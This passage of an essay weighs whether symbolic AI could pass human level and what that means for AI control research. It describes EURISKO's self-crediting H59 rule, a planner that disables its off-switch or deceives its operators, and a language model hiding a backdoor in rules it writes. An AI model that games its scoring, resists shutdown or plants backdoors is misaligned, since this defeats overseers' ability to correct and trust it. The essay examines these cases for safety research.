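*In time* is more promising. Soon after learned systems pass human level, many of them could work on a rule-based system, and some customers might still want one because it was cheaper to run or easier to inspect. If half of the successes came in that period, the chance of *in time* would be about 1%. But better AI programmers would barely raise the estimate for *ever*. Raising the cost input from 0.8 to 0.95 increases it only from 1.9% to 2.3%, because explicitness, speed and perception keep it low.

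The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecast. If governments stopped the development of learned systems for a century, two-thirds of the hand-written route's chances of ever succeeding would fall within the halt, and its probability of being first would rise to about 0.08%. Even with a longer halt, that probability could not exceed 0.12%, the estimate that the route ever succeeds. The effect on the machine-written route would depend on the terms of the halt, because existing models could still write rules if governments allowed people to use them.

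## Which safety problems a rule-based system would keep

A route with a small chance of success could still be worth pursuing if it led to much safer AI. Some people who worry about AI risk argue that the world should agree to use logic, even though it works worse, if neural networks would probably kill everyone and logic probably wouldn't. Whether logic has that advantage depends on which dangers come from neural networks and which come from any capable system that pursues a goal. The table gives a judgement for a symbolic system that has somehow passed human level.

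| Problem | Hand-written rules | Machine-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals formed unseen in training | Vanishes while the rules stay fixed | Shrinks, but the author's goals may get in |
| Badly specified objectives | Stays | Stays |
| Pull toward resources and self-preservation | Stays if the system makes long-term plans | Stays if the system makes long-term plans |
| Gaming the measure of success | Stays if the system learns or searches by score | Stays |
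| Unpredictable behaviour in new situations | Shrinks | Shrinks less |

Such a system probably couldn't pass human level with a fixed set of hand-written rules, because it would have to learn things nobody had told it. Once it adds and changes its own rules, as EURISKO did, the machine-written column is the better guide to its safety problems.

### Goals and objectives

Many different goals can produce the same behaviour while a neural network is training, and the goal it learns is not written out explicitly in the network. For instance, a delivery robot trained only at houses with red doormats may have learned to look for red doormats rather than the right address. MYCIN did not have this problem, because its builders wrote its top-level goal as a rule, and that rule did not change.

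Engineers can write a goal down explicitly and still choose the wrong one. Suppose they tell a program like MYCIN to choose whatever treatment gives each patient the best chance of recovery. If a combination of drugs cures 96% of patients and a single drug cures 95%, the program will choose the combination for everyone, and bacteria will gradually become resistant to all the drugs in it. The engineers can add a penalty for each extra drug, but then they have to decide how many future infections one present cure is worth.

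A hospital committee could at least read that number and argue about it, which it can't do with a preference spread across a neural network. But a language model has learned a great deal from text about what doctors care about, even if it doesn't always act on it, while a rule-based system has only what someone wrote into it. Any rule about what people want would run into the same kind of exceptions that made "people love their children" so hard to encode.

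EURISKO had a small version of this problem when it worked on Lisp programs. One of its rules was to replace a function with a faster one that could often do the same job. Lenat reports that EURISKO found it could use NCONC instead of APPEND. Both functions join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, whereas NCONC alters the original, which can corrupt any other part of the program that uses it. The rule accounted for the time saved but not for the damage. EURISKO also discovered how to overwrite some basic Lisp objects that its own environment depended on, and Lenat had trouble stopping it.

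### Staying switched on

A planning program can resist being switched off even if nobody gives it the goal of surviving. For example, a planner whose goal is to keep a port's cranes running all night might have an explicit model of the port that includes the computer it runs on, since a fault there would stop the cranes.

1. Its first plan keeps the cranes running with probability 0.9, provided that nobody switches the computer off.
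2. The operators switch it off on one night in five, so the plan's real chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
3. A second plan adds a step that disables the switch. Its chance of success is 0.9.
4. The planner picks the second plan.

A plan to acquire spare generators would score well for the same reason. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the general argument in 2008, before neural networks dominated the field. It applies to any system that has a goal, a model of the world and a good way to search for plans.

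Symbolic planning has an advantage here because the plan is a list of steps, so a supervisor can read "disable the switch" before anything happens and forbid it. But the planner may then find another step with the same effect, such as sending a false message that tells the operators to go home. The designers would have to forbid the effect rather than the step, which would require a definition of interference that covers methods they haven't thought of.

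MYCIN did not pose this problem because it advised on one patient at a time and had no model of itself. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work would have to carry out long projects, and for that it would need information about anything that could interrupt them, including a shutdown.

### The rule that credited itself

EURISKO gave each concept and heuristic a number called Worth, of up to 1,000. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, the energy gun in the *Traveller* game started at 500 and eventually fell to 100. Each concept also had a slot for its creator. At first these slots all named Lenat, but more and more of them came to name the heuristic that had produced the concept.

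One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he couldn't see what was so good about it. He found out only by monitoring it closely as it ran. Whenever EURISKO made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In a later summary on LessWrong, the rule recorded itself as the creator of useful heuristics. In Lenat's 1983 account, it recorded itself as the source of conjectures, which are statements that EURISKO treated as possibly true. The difference is small, and in both versions the rule gained its score without discovering anything.

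EURISKO, a rule-based program, favoured rules with a high Worth score. It happened to write a rule, H59, that raised its own Worth. H59 had no concept of credit or cheating, but the scoring didn't distinguish it from a useful rule. Learned systems exploit flaws in their rewards in much the same way, but EURISKO shows that the problem doesn't require a neural network.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. EURISKO's rules had full access to its code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually stopped the rules from modifying a small part of the program, which he called a "meta-level". An experiment that Lenat called ill-advised produced another heuristic, under which EURISKO should delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

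The case also supports the hope that symbolic systems are easier to repair. Once Lenat understood H59, he could explain exactly what it did. A similar tendency in a neural network might be spread over millions of numbers that also serve other purposes.

AlphaEvolve, a modern program that evolves code, has a protection much like Lenat's. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes how mathematicians used it to look for functions that rank singularities, the points where a shape stops being smooth. AlphaEvolve could rewrite the ranking function but not the code that scored it, so no function could credit itself as H59 had. This didn't guarantee that the scoring was a good measure, so the mathematicians still had to watch for perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a flaw in the scoring.

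### Reading 25 million rules

A person can read any one rule in a symbolic system, but safety depends on what the rules do together. Someone who spent a minute on each rule would need about 208 working years to read a knowledge base of 25 million rules, which is somewhat smaller than Cyc. If each rule interacted with only 100 others, checking the 1.25 billion pairs at that pace would take more than 10,000 working years. Interactions could also involve many more than two rules, since Cyc's arguments can be a hundred steps long. Software could do some of this work, such as searching for contradictions, but two rules can lead to a harmful decision without contradicting each other.

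Mistakes in a rule-based system are much easier to explain afterwards. An investigator can follow the chain of rules behind a decision, as MYCIN's users did by typing WHY, and correct the faulty rule. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes two competing ideas of interpretability, seeing how a model works and getting an explanation after the fact. It also questions the common claim that simple linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks aren't. MYCIN did well by either standard, but it had only 500 rules.

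Engineers can test an unusual case, if they think of it, and see exactly which rules apply. A rule-based system's behaviour in new situations should therefore be easier to understand than a neural network's. A time limit on the search for exceptions makes the system somewhat less predictable, because the same rules may give a different answer on a slower computer.

Large programs written by people show how explicit code can become unmanageable. In *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a plan for their AI company Conjecture, Leahy and Alfour (2024) retell a former Oracle employee's account of Oracle's database code. The code has millions of lines and thousands of settings that affect one another, and nobody knows how it all works. After changing a line, a programmer runs millions of tests, which takes days, and thousands of them fail. This is one person's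 story, but it's a useful warning about a store of 25 million rules. Leahy and Alfour consider neural networks even worse, because Oracle's programmers can at least test each part of the code separately.

Machine-written code can become messy sooner. In an experiment called Voyager, GPT-4 played *Minecraft* by writing short programs that later programs could reuse. Some were general skills, such as one for mining coal. Others were much less useful to reuse, such as one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining exactly five pieces of coal. A library of millions of such programs would be hard to read, even though each program is easy to read on its own.

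### Labels

Readable names can also make a system seem better understood than it is. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the example of a small causal model of a pavement. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The labels make the model look easy to understand, but its calculations don't use them. The same model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, the model would behave the same, but a reader couldn't tell what it described.

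Yudkowsky had proposed a similar renaming test to argue that Cyc knew almost nothing. Wentworth draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Researchers do this for one concept when they find a part of a neural network that responds reliably to trees. Reading the label "tree" in a logical system isn't enough, because the label doesn't establish that the symbol tracks trees. He adds that it may be lucky that neural networks are winning, since at least nobody can mistake them for something readable.

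A reader objected that a tree detector based on green pixels is easy to understand, because anyone can predict that it will fail in an autumn wood. Wentworth replied that it isn't interpretable as a tree detector, since "tree" is the wrong interpretation. They were partly arguing about the word "interpretable", but the reader's point matters for safety because it's useful to know in advance how a system will fail, regardless of its label.

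Another reader pointed out that the inference method in a logical or probabilistic system is known. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a familiar inference algorithm over a huge hidden model, they would consider it great progress, and with a symbolic system, they would know the algorithm from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument, which is probably the best reason to think a large symbolic system would still be somewhat easier to understand.

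Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task. But if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. Byrnes would have claimed only that systems based on logic or probability can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

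Byrnes's version is easier to defend, and it applies better to machine-written rules than to hand-written ones. Cyc's staff chose each symbol's name and wrote axioms for it, so the names are informative. Such names can still become inaccurate, as variable names may in ordinary programs. If a machine inferred a billion concepts from data, most of them might have no suitable English name.

### What MIRI hoped to read

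The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, hoped to avoid such a mess without typing in facts by hand. Its early plan was for people to understand how an AI learned and made decisions. The AI would turn observations into beliefs in a known format, update them by a known rule, and choose actions by an explicit measure of how good their results would be. A small team would first work out the mathematics of a system that can rewrite itself, then prove that each new version would keep the goals of the last one. Even if nobody could follow the AI's beliefs, its builders would have a proof that its goals stayed the same.

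Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, questioned whether any rule-based design would have been much more readable. He was answering a 2022 tweet in which Yudkowsky complained about inscrutable matrices with billions of numbers. Byrnes asked where an AI would get a fact like "tires are usually black". If programmers typed in all such facts, the code would become too long and complicated to understand, since some tires aren't black and muddy ones don't look black. If the AI learned them, its learning algorithm could be short and clear, but the algorithm that produced GPT-3 was also short and clear, and the model it produced is still inscrutable.

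In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) argued that models are hard to read because of their subject matter. A model that predicts all human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent an understanding of the whole world, so it would be hard to read at first in any format, but 1a3orn didn't think it would have to stay that way. Researchers had already found parts of networks that responded to ideas as abstract as Catholicism, and had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

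Others were less sure the outcome had been inevitable. A different learning algorithm might have stored each concept in a standard structure with a known function, so people could understand the role of any concept, even among a billion. People might also need to read only the AI's goals, not everything it knew. But a goal such as keeping people healthy has to refer to the AI's learned concept of a person. If that concept is slightly wrong, the AI could follow its goal perfectly and still harm people.

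MIRI's plan also assumed that an AI's decision-making part would be separate from its knowledge and much simpler. In today's language models, the two are mixed together in one network, and nobody knows how to extract the decision-making part and attach it to a different body of knowledge. The assumption failed for the systems developers built, but this doesn't show that it had to fail for every system. An AI needs so much knowledge that the system as a whole would be very hard to keep readable, but there is less reason to think that its decision-making had to be unreadable.

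### Restricting how a system is built

Someone replying to Byrnes argued that reading a finished system is the wrong approach to security. In any field, people secure a complicated system by restricting how they build it, rather than building it by any method and securing it afterwards. Programmers can often prove that a program is secure if they write it in a suitable formal language, but it's much harder to prove anything about a program file found on the internet.

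The reply used the Collatz conjecture as an example. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody had proved this at the time of the discussion in August 2025. A program containing such a process might therefore have a simple property that its builders couldn't prove, so they should use methods that keep such processes out. Another participant pointed out that computers had checked the conjecture up to 2^71, which covers every 64-bit starting number.

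Byrnes suggested a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of a program, as a better example. Programmers can easily avoid putting backdoors in code they write themselves, but they may never find one in a finished program from someone else.

Restricted construction has worked in real systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes a US defence research programme that used software components with mathematical proofs of correctness, including the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attack by testers, even in a manned helicopter. The method is hard to extend to large programs because the work of proving them correct has grown too fast with their size. The case for explicit code is therefore good for small, critical parts of a system, but much weaker for a whole general intelligence.

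### Safety through explicit models

Researchers now mostly try to surround a powerful AI with explicit parts that people can check. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues called a family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI". In each approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification within the model.

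For a power grid, the world model might describe how generators respond to demand, and the specification might limit the yearly chance of a blackout to one in a million. The proof concerns the controller's effects on the grid, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

Some proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction and eventually comes to rest. If engineers can find a similar quantity for a power grid, called a Lyapunov function, that falls after any disturbance, they can prove that the grid will settle again. An AI can search for a Lyapunov function by any method, however obscure, while a much simpler program checks the answer.

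ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme along these lines, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The original hope was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such checks. By May 2026, Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, the programme's first director, considered timely international agreement less likely. General AI models had also improved so quickly that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools for proving and checking, with cybersecurity as the first application.

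Other researchers want the explicit model to develop along with the AI. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a symbolic summary that software can check. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes turning parts of what a network has learned into verified code. It notes that a physicist could program a method for steering a rocket, but could not program the method they use to recognise their mother. Perception limits this approach much as it limited expert systems.

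Conjecture's plan relies more on people reading code. An AI would store new skills as short programs, and people could review each one before it runs, monitor it while it runs and examine a record afterwards. Conjecture wants to prevent messy programs like Voyager's by using stricter programming languages and measures of complexity.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that a program can pass a set of tests by handling only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Proofs therefore make this kind of gaming much harder, and they would help with the weak tests that AlphaEvolve's users had to watch for. But a proof can't correct a bad specification. If engineers proved that a firewall admits only people with a valid password, a thief with a stolen password would still get in. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, people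 will rely mainly on the specifications and assumptions being right, and will have to examine them carefully.

### Trusting the author

A capable AI system that writes the rules could also hide a backdoor in them. Suppose a language model writes the rules for a chemical plant. One reasonable rule lets engineers skip the usual approvals when the plant is in maintenance mode. Another, a million rules away, switches on maintenance mode when a certain meter reads exactly 4,417. A reviewer might mistake the second rule for a detail of the equipment, and tests would probably never produce that reading. Deleting the language model afterwards wouldn't remove the backdoor.

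Proofs reduce the need for trust, since a small, reliable program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. If the engineers require a proof that only a supervisor's key can switch on maintenance mode, the hidden rule fails the check. But someone has to think of that requirement, and if the language model also writes the specification, it can leave the requirement out.

ARIA's programme assumes that AI can help with proofs without people trusting it blindly. Ammann considers how much it can help an open question, because the answer still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is. Having a language model write the rules therefore doesn't avoid the danger that it formed goals in training that nobody noticed. A model with such goals could write them into the rules wherever no proof or careful reader would catch them.

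## What the probability means for control research

Control researchers have to choose their methods years before anyone knows what kind of system will first pass human level, and most of them now study learned systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, covers only models that gain their abilities through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's numbers to reduce its error. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training processes. If a system like MYCIN passed human level first, it would have no training process to add them to, and much of this work would be wasted.

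### Christiano's programme

Paul Christiano faced the same choice in the mid-2010s, when it was much less clear which methods would prevail. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay from his "AI Control" blog, he proposed looking for methods that keep working, and ideally work better, as AI systems become more capable. His example of a method that fails this test is a button the user presses to reward a learning system for doing a task well. This works only while the user can judge the results. A system much better than the user at planning parties will learn to produce plans that look good to the user, and may eventually manipulate or threaten the user to get the button pressed.

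Christiano added that a method can be scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress, because AI improves in more than one way. He began with kinds that were easy to foresee, such as faster computers and better training, and left less likely ones for later.

His main proposal, ALBA, has people and weaker AI helpers train a stronger system. A person first trains a weak system by judging its work. The person then teams up with copies of that system, and together they can judge harder work than the person could alone. The team trains a stronger system, copies of that system join the next team, and the process repeats. The team can judge slowly because it checks only a small sample of the work. If a system makes a million decisions and the team spends a day on each of 20, the checking takes 20 days. For this to be safe, each team must be more capable than the system it trains and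 must be able to tell how that system reached its answers. Other people or programs must also search for situations in which the system would behave badly.

Christiano explains why people need such helpers in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The operators can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

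Christiano (2018) collected the later form of the programme in *Iterated Amplification*. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he couldn't see a single consistent version in which the whole scheme worked, and that Christiano's answers to some of his questions seemed to make other difficulties worse.

Whatever its merits for learned systems, ALBA needs something that changes in response to judgements, and MYCIN's rules did not.

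### The missing number

Neither *Scalable AI control* nor Christiano's essay on logic estimates the likelihood that expert-system methods could scale past human level. The nearest figures on his blog concern learned systems. In November 2016 he gave a probability of more than 10% to "prosaic AGI", by which he meant AI that can replicate human behaviour and that developers build without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. The remaining probability included ideas nobody had thought of yet, so it provides very little evidence about rule-based systems.

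He was therefore willing to build a research programme around a kind of AI that he thought might well not come first, partly because he could study it straight away. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later, and existing methods were much more likely to produce AI that early.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and that existing methods have a 50% chance of being responsible if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability that existing methods are responsible is then 14%. If early arrival matters ten times as much as later arrival, existing methods account for 37% of the total importance. The same weighting makes hand-written expert systems less important, because writing their rules would take so long.

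In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, Christiano writes that systems relying on hand-coded rules for most of their real work "may be on the wrong side of the history". He argues that logic is a good language for stating a problem but often a terrible way to store knowledge. For example, someone who learns the order of several things will picture them on a line, not list every pair. With 100 things, that means 100 positions instead of 4,950 comparisons.

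### Taylor's objection

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on alignment at MIRI, objected in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017) that ALBA did not cover kinds of AI other than learned systems. She had no general objection to studying learned systems, and her own 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, presented a research agenda for the case in which future AI resembles present-day machine learning.

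1. Christiano wanted good actors to be able to match any powerful system that bad actors might build, without giving up their own values.
2. ALBA can produce a safe equivalent of a system only to the extent that learning explains what the system can do.
3. Learning requires feedback. Recognising objects is fine, because someone can tell the system whether it was right. Philosophy isn't, because a person who gives feedback on an argument needs some way of judging it that didn't come from feedback.
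4. Some powerful systems might get their abilities from search, logic or other reasoning that is hard to learn.
5. ALBA would have no safe equivalent of such a system, so whoever built one could outcompete the people using ALBA.

Taylor gave three examples. Engineers might copy the organisation of the human brain without being able to explain its intelligence as learning. A system might evolve in one large simulated world. Or people might come to understand reasoning well enough to write a program that reasons as they do, which is the old hope of symbolic AI.

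Christiano accepted most of her description, including that learning was only one of several things driving AI forward. He gave three reasons for working on learning first: it was the dominant part of powerful AI, it posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques under discussion, and it seemed to be the hard part of analysing the alternatives too.

### The replies in 2026

The claim that learning dominates has held up well, since the strongest AI models of 2026 are all learned systems. Christiano also said that this dominance made learning easier to study, and researchers can now test control methods on capable learned systems. They can't do this with a powerful symbolic system, because nobody has built one. But current models write and run programs as they work, so controlling them also means watching what those programs do.

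It is less certain that learning is the harder safety problem, since no symbolic system has been capable enough to be dangerous. The difference is clearest with fixed, hand-written rules, which can't form an unnoticed goal in training. It is smaller with a program that rewrites itself, as EURISKO did when it wrote the rule that credited itself. Christiano was probably right that learning is harder to make safe, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with MYCIN would suggest.

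His claim about analysing the alternatives is strongest for machine-written rules, where the hardest question is whether to trust the learned language model that wrote them. It also applies to hybrids, because they contain a neural network. It is weakest for hand-written rules, which involve no learning and are difficult to analyse because millions of them interact. But hand-written rules are also the least likely route to human level.

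The pure-reasoning rival Taylor described hasn't appeared, but her point about feedback still matters. Learned systems need some measure of success, and people can score a proof or a program much more easily than a philosophical argument. ALBA's helpers were supposed to make such judgements easier. If they can't, learned systems will have the gap she described, even if no symbolic competitor ever exploits it.

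### Parts that fit together safely

Christiano hoped eventually to have safe versions of every important ingredient of AI that people could also combine safely. He contrasted this with what he called a caricature of MIRI's view, that learning leads to disaster and researchers need an alternative to it. He thought researchers could add search and planning to ALBA straightforwardly.

In the discussion under Taylor's post, Christiano asked whether he would have to understand how another engineer had designed a SAT solver before he could trust his own reasoning with its help. Another participant replied that an AI could safely use a SAT solver for some purposes, because it can check the solver's answers. In the Pythagorean triples problem, for example, a short program can check whether a division found by the solver is valid, but confirming that no valid division exists requires a proof, which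 can be far too long for a person to read.

But a system made of safe parts isn't always safe. Suppose one program only lists possible plans and another only predicts which plans a manager will approve. Neither does much harm alone, but together they can search through millions of plans for one that the manager would approve by mistake. A safe inference engine would therefore be useful, but researchers would still have to study what happens when a learned system uses it.

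### How much research would survive

Let *p* be the probability that the first systems past human level are symbolic, and *t* the share of current control research that would still be useful if they were. With probability 1 − *p* all the research keeps its use, and with probability *p* only the share *t* does. The expected share still useful is

(1 − *p*) + *pt* = 1 − *p*(1 − *t*).

| Probability that symbolic systems come first (*p*) | *t* = 0.1 | *t* = 0.3 | *t* = 0.6 |
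| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| 30% | 73% | 79% | 88% |

The top row is close to the earlier estimate for the hand-written and machine-written routes together. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, a researcher who studies learned systems should expect to lose less than 2% of the value of the work. If the probability were 30%, the loss would be about a fifth, which is serious but wouldn't justify abandoning research on learned systems.

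Nobody has measured *t*, and 0.3 is a guess. DeepMind's plan gives some idea of what it would include. The plan's first line of defence is to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals, and most of those methods wouldn't apply to a system without a neural network. The second is meant for cases where that training may have failed. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, so they limit what it can reach and monitor what it does. Those measures work from outside the system and should carry over fairly well, as should tests for dangerous abilities. The share would be higher if a model wrote the rules, because people would still need to control that model.

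The model leaves out a more likely way for research to lose its value, the replacement of one kind of learned system by another. Steven Byrnes expects this in *Foom & Doom 2*. He argues that language models get their competence largely by imitating people, which makes it easy to coax helpful and honest behaviour out of them. He expects a later, brain-like kind of AI to get its competence entirely from reinforcement learning. If this change has a 20% chance of happening and 60% of current research would survive it, the expected loss is 8%. The expected loss from a success of symbolic AI is 1.4% when *p* is 2% and *t* is 0.3. A researcher worried about studying the wrong kind of AI should therefore probably worry more about the next learning method than about the return of expert systems.

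### The case for a small hedge

If *p* is low, most of the effort should go to learned systems, but whether anyone should study symbolic systems also depends on how much of that research would still be useful if learned systems or hybrids came first. If *s* is that share, the expected useful share of the research is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*. The table shows how many times as productive an hour of research on symbolic systems would have to be to match an hour spent on learned systems when *t* is 0.3.

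| Share useful for learned systems and hybrids (*s*) | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 499 times | 49 times |
| 0.1 | 9.8 times | 8.4 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 times | 3.1 times |

If control research on symbolic systems overlaps substantially with control research on hybrids, the exact value of *p* hardly matters. A funder can learn more by asking what a project would do for hybrids than by arguing over whether the probability is 0.2% or 2%.

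Tools for checking machine-written code would be useful even if symbolic AI doesn't scale past human level, because language models already write code that people depend on. ARIA is funding work of this kind without assuming that symbolic AI will succeed. Methods for keeping 25 million hand-written rules consistent would be much less useful outside symbolic AI.

Christiano's work on logic is another example of overlap. In *Learning and logic* he points out that learning works best when a system can observe whether it succeeded, but people will also want answers they can't check that way, such as the mass of a newly discovered particle. He proposed training one system to give probabilities to logical statements and a second to find contradictions among those probabilities. For example, the first might give a 70% probability that a bridge is safe, 50% that it is safe and its steel is sound,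 and 30% that it is safe and its steel is faulty. The last two should add up to 70%, but they add up to 80%, so the second system scores a point for finding the contradiction.

Repeated challenges can expose subtle errors. The first system might be confident that a statement holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next, but not confident that it holds for 1,000,000. If the second system keeps halving the range, it will need about 20 questions to find two neighbouring numbers on which the first system's answers conflict.

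A serious weakness of the scheme is that the first system will always contradict itself somewhere, so the second has to look for contradictions that matter to the question people care about. In Arbital's copy of the essay, Christiano writes that without a solution to this problem "the whole thing is useless". But the problem is worth studying whether or not expert systems ever scale, because the scheme uses learned systems for the reasoning and logic only for the test.

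Neglect can also justify a little work with no overlap. If each doubling of effort on a topic produces the same amount of progress, it is best to divide researchers in proportion to each topic's expected usefulness. At a *p* of 2%, that would put about one control researcher in fifty on purely symbolic systems, and at 0.2% about one in five hundred. Those shares are probably upper limits, because without a capable symbolic system researchers would have nothing to test their ideas on and might find little useful work to do.

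Finally, the value of starting control research early depends on how much warning researchers would get. Suppose control methods for a symbolic system take five years to develop. If such a system needs 20 years to go from its first clear successes to human level, researchers can safely wait for those successes. If it needs two, researchers who wait would finish three years after the system reaches human level, and starting earlier could remove some or all of that delay.

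The hand-written route would almost certainly give plenty of warning, since even a workable project would need decades to write its axioms. The machine-written route might not, because AI agents improved enormously at freelance projects within 13 months, and rules written by such agents could conceivably improve as quickly. Shah and colleagues make a related point about learned systems, warning that if AI automates research, developers may have very little calendar time to notice and respond to a new problem. The part of the hedge worth funding now is therefore work on machine-written systems, which also overlaps most with everything else.

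### Signs of symbolic progress

A small hedge would be easier to defend if somebody also watched for evidence that it ought to grow. These developments would be good reasons to move more researchers to symbolic systems:

- A program with no neural network at run time completes 10% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index or a similar test of varied work. Its developers should delete the model that wrote it before the test begins.
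- Such a program works from ordinary photographs and unedited sentences, with nobody turning them into lists of objects or formulas first. Its rules should also be readable. A program that relies on millions of stored numbers would be evidence about learning rather than about rules.
- The number of rules grows more slowly than the range of work they cover. If a program doubles the number of professions it can handle with only 10% more rules, it has found general knowledge that Cyc's staff never managed to write down.
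- A project like Cyc starts adding reliable axioms several times as fast per person, because the system reads texts and checks the results for itself.
- Developers replace a neural network with explicit rules because the rules are more accurate, in a field where both have had years of work. This would reverse what happened to Stockfish.
- Governments enforce a long ban on training large neural networks, which would leave symbolic methods with fewer competitors.

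Any one of these signs could be a fluke or a result of the test's design. The first two together would be much stronger evidence, because they would mean that rule-based systems could handle varied work and perception, which has been their weakest point. Funders could then reasonably pay for a full research programme without waiting for the other signs, since a program that reached 10% might not stay there for long.

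Other results will attract attention but won't be good reasons to change plans, such as a hybrid system that wins a mathematics contest or a knowledge base that is larger than Cyc's but can't do anything new.
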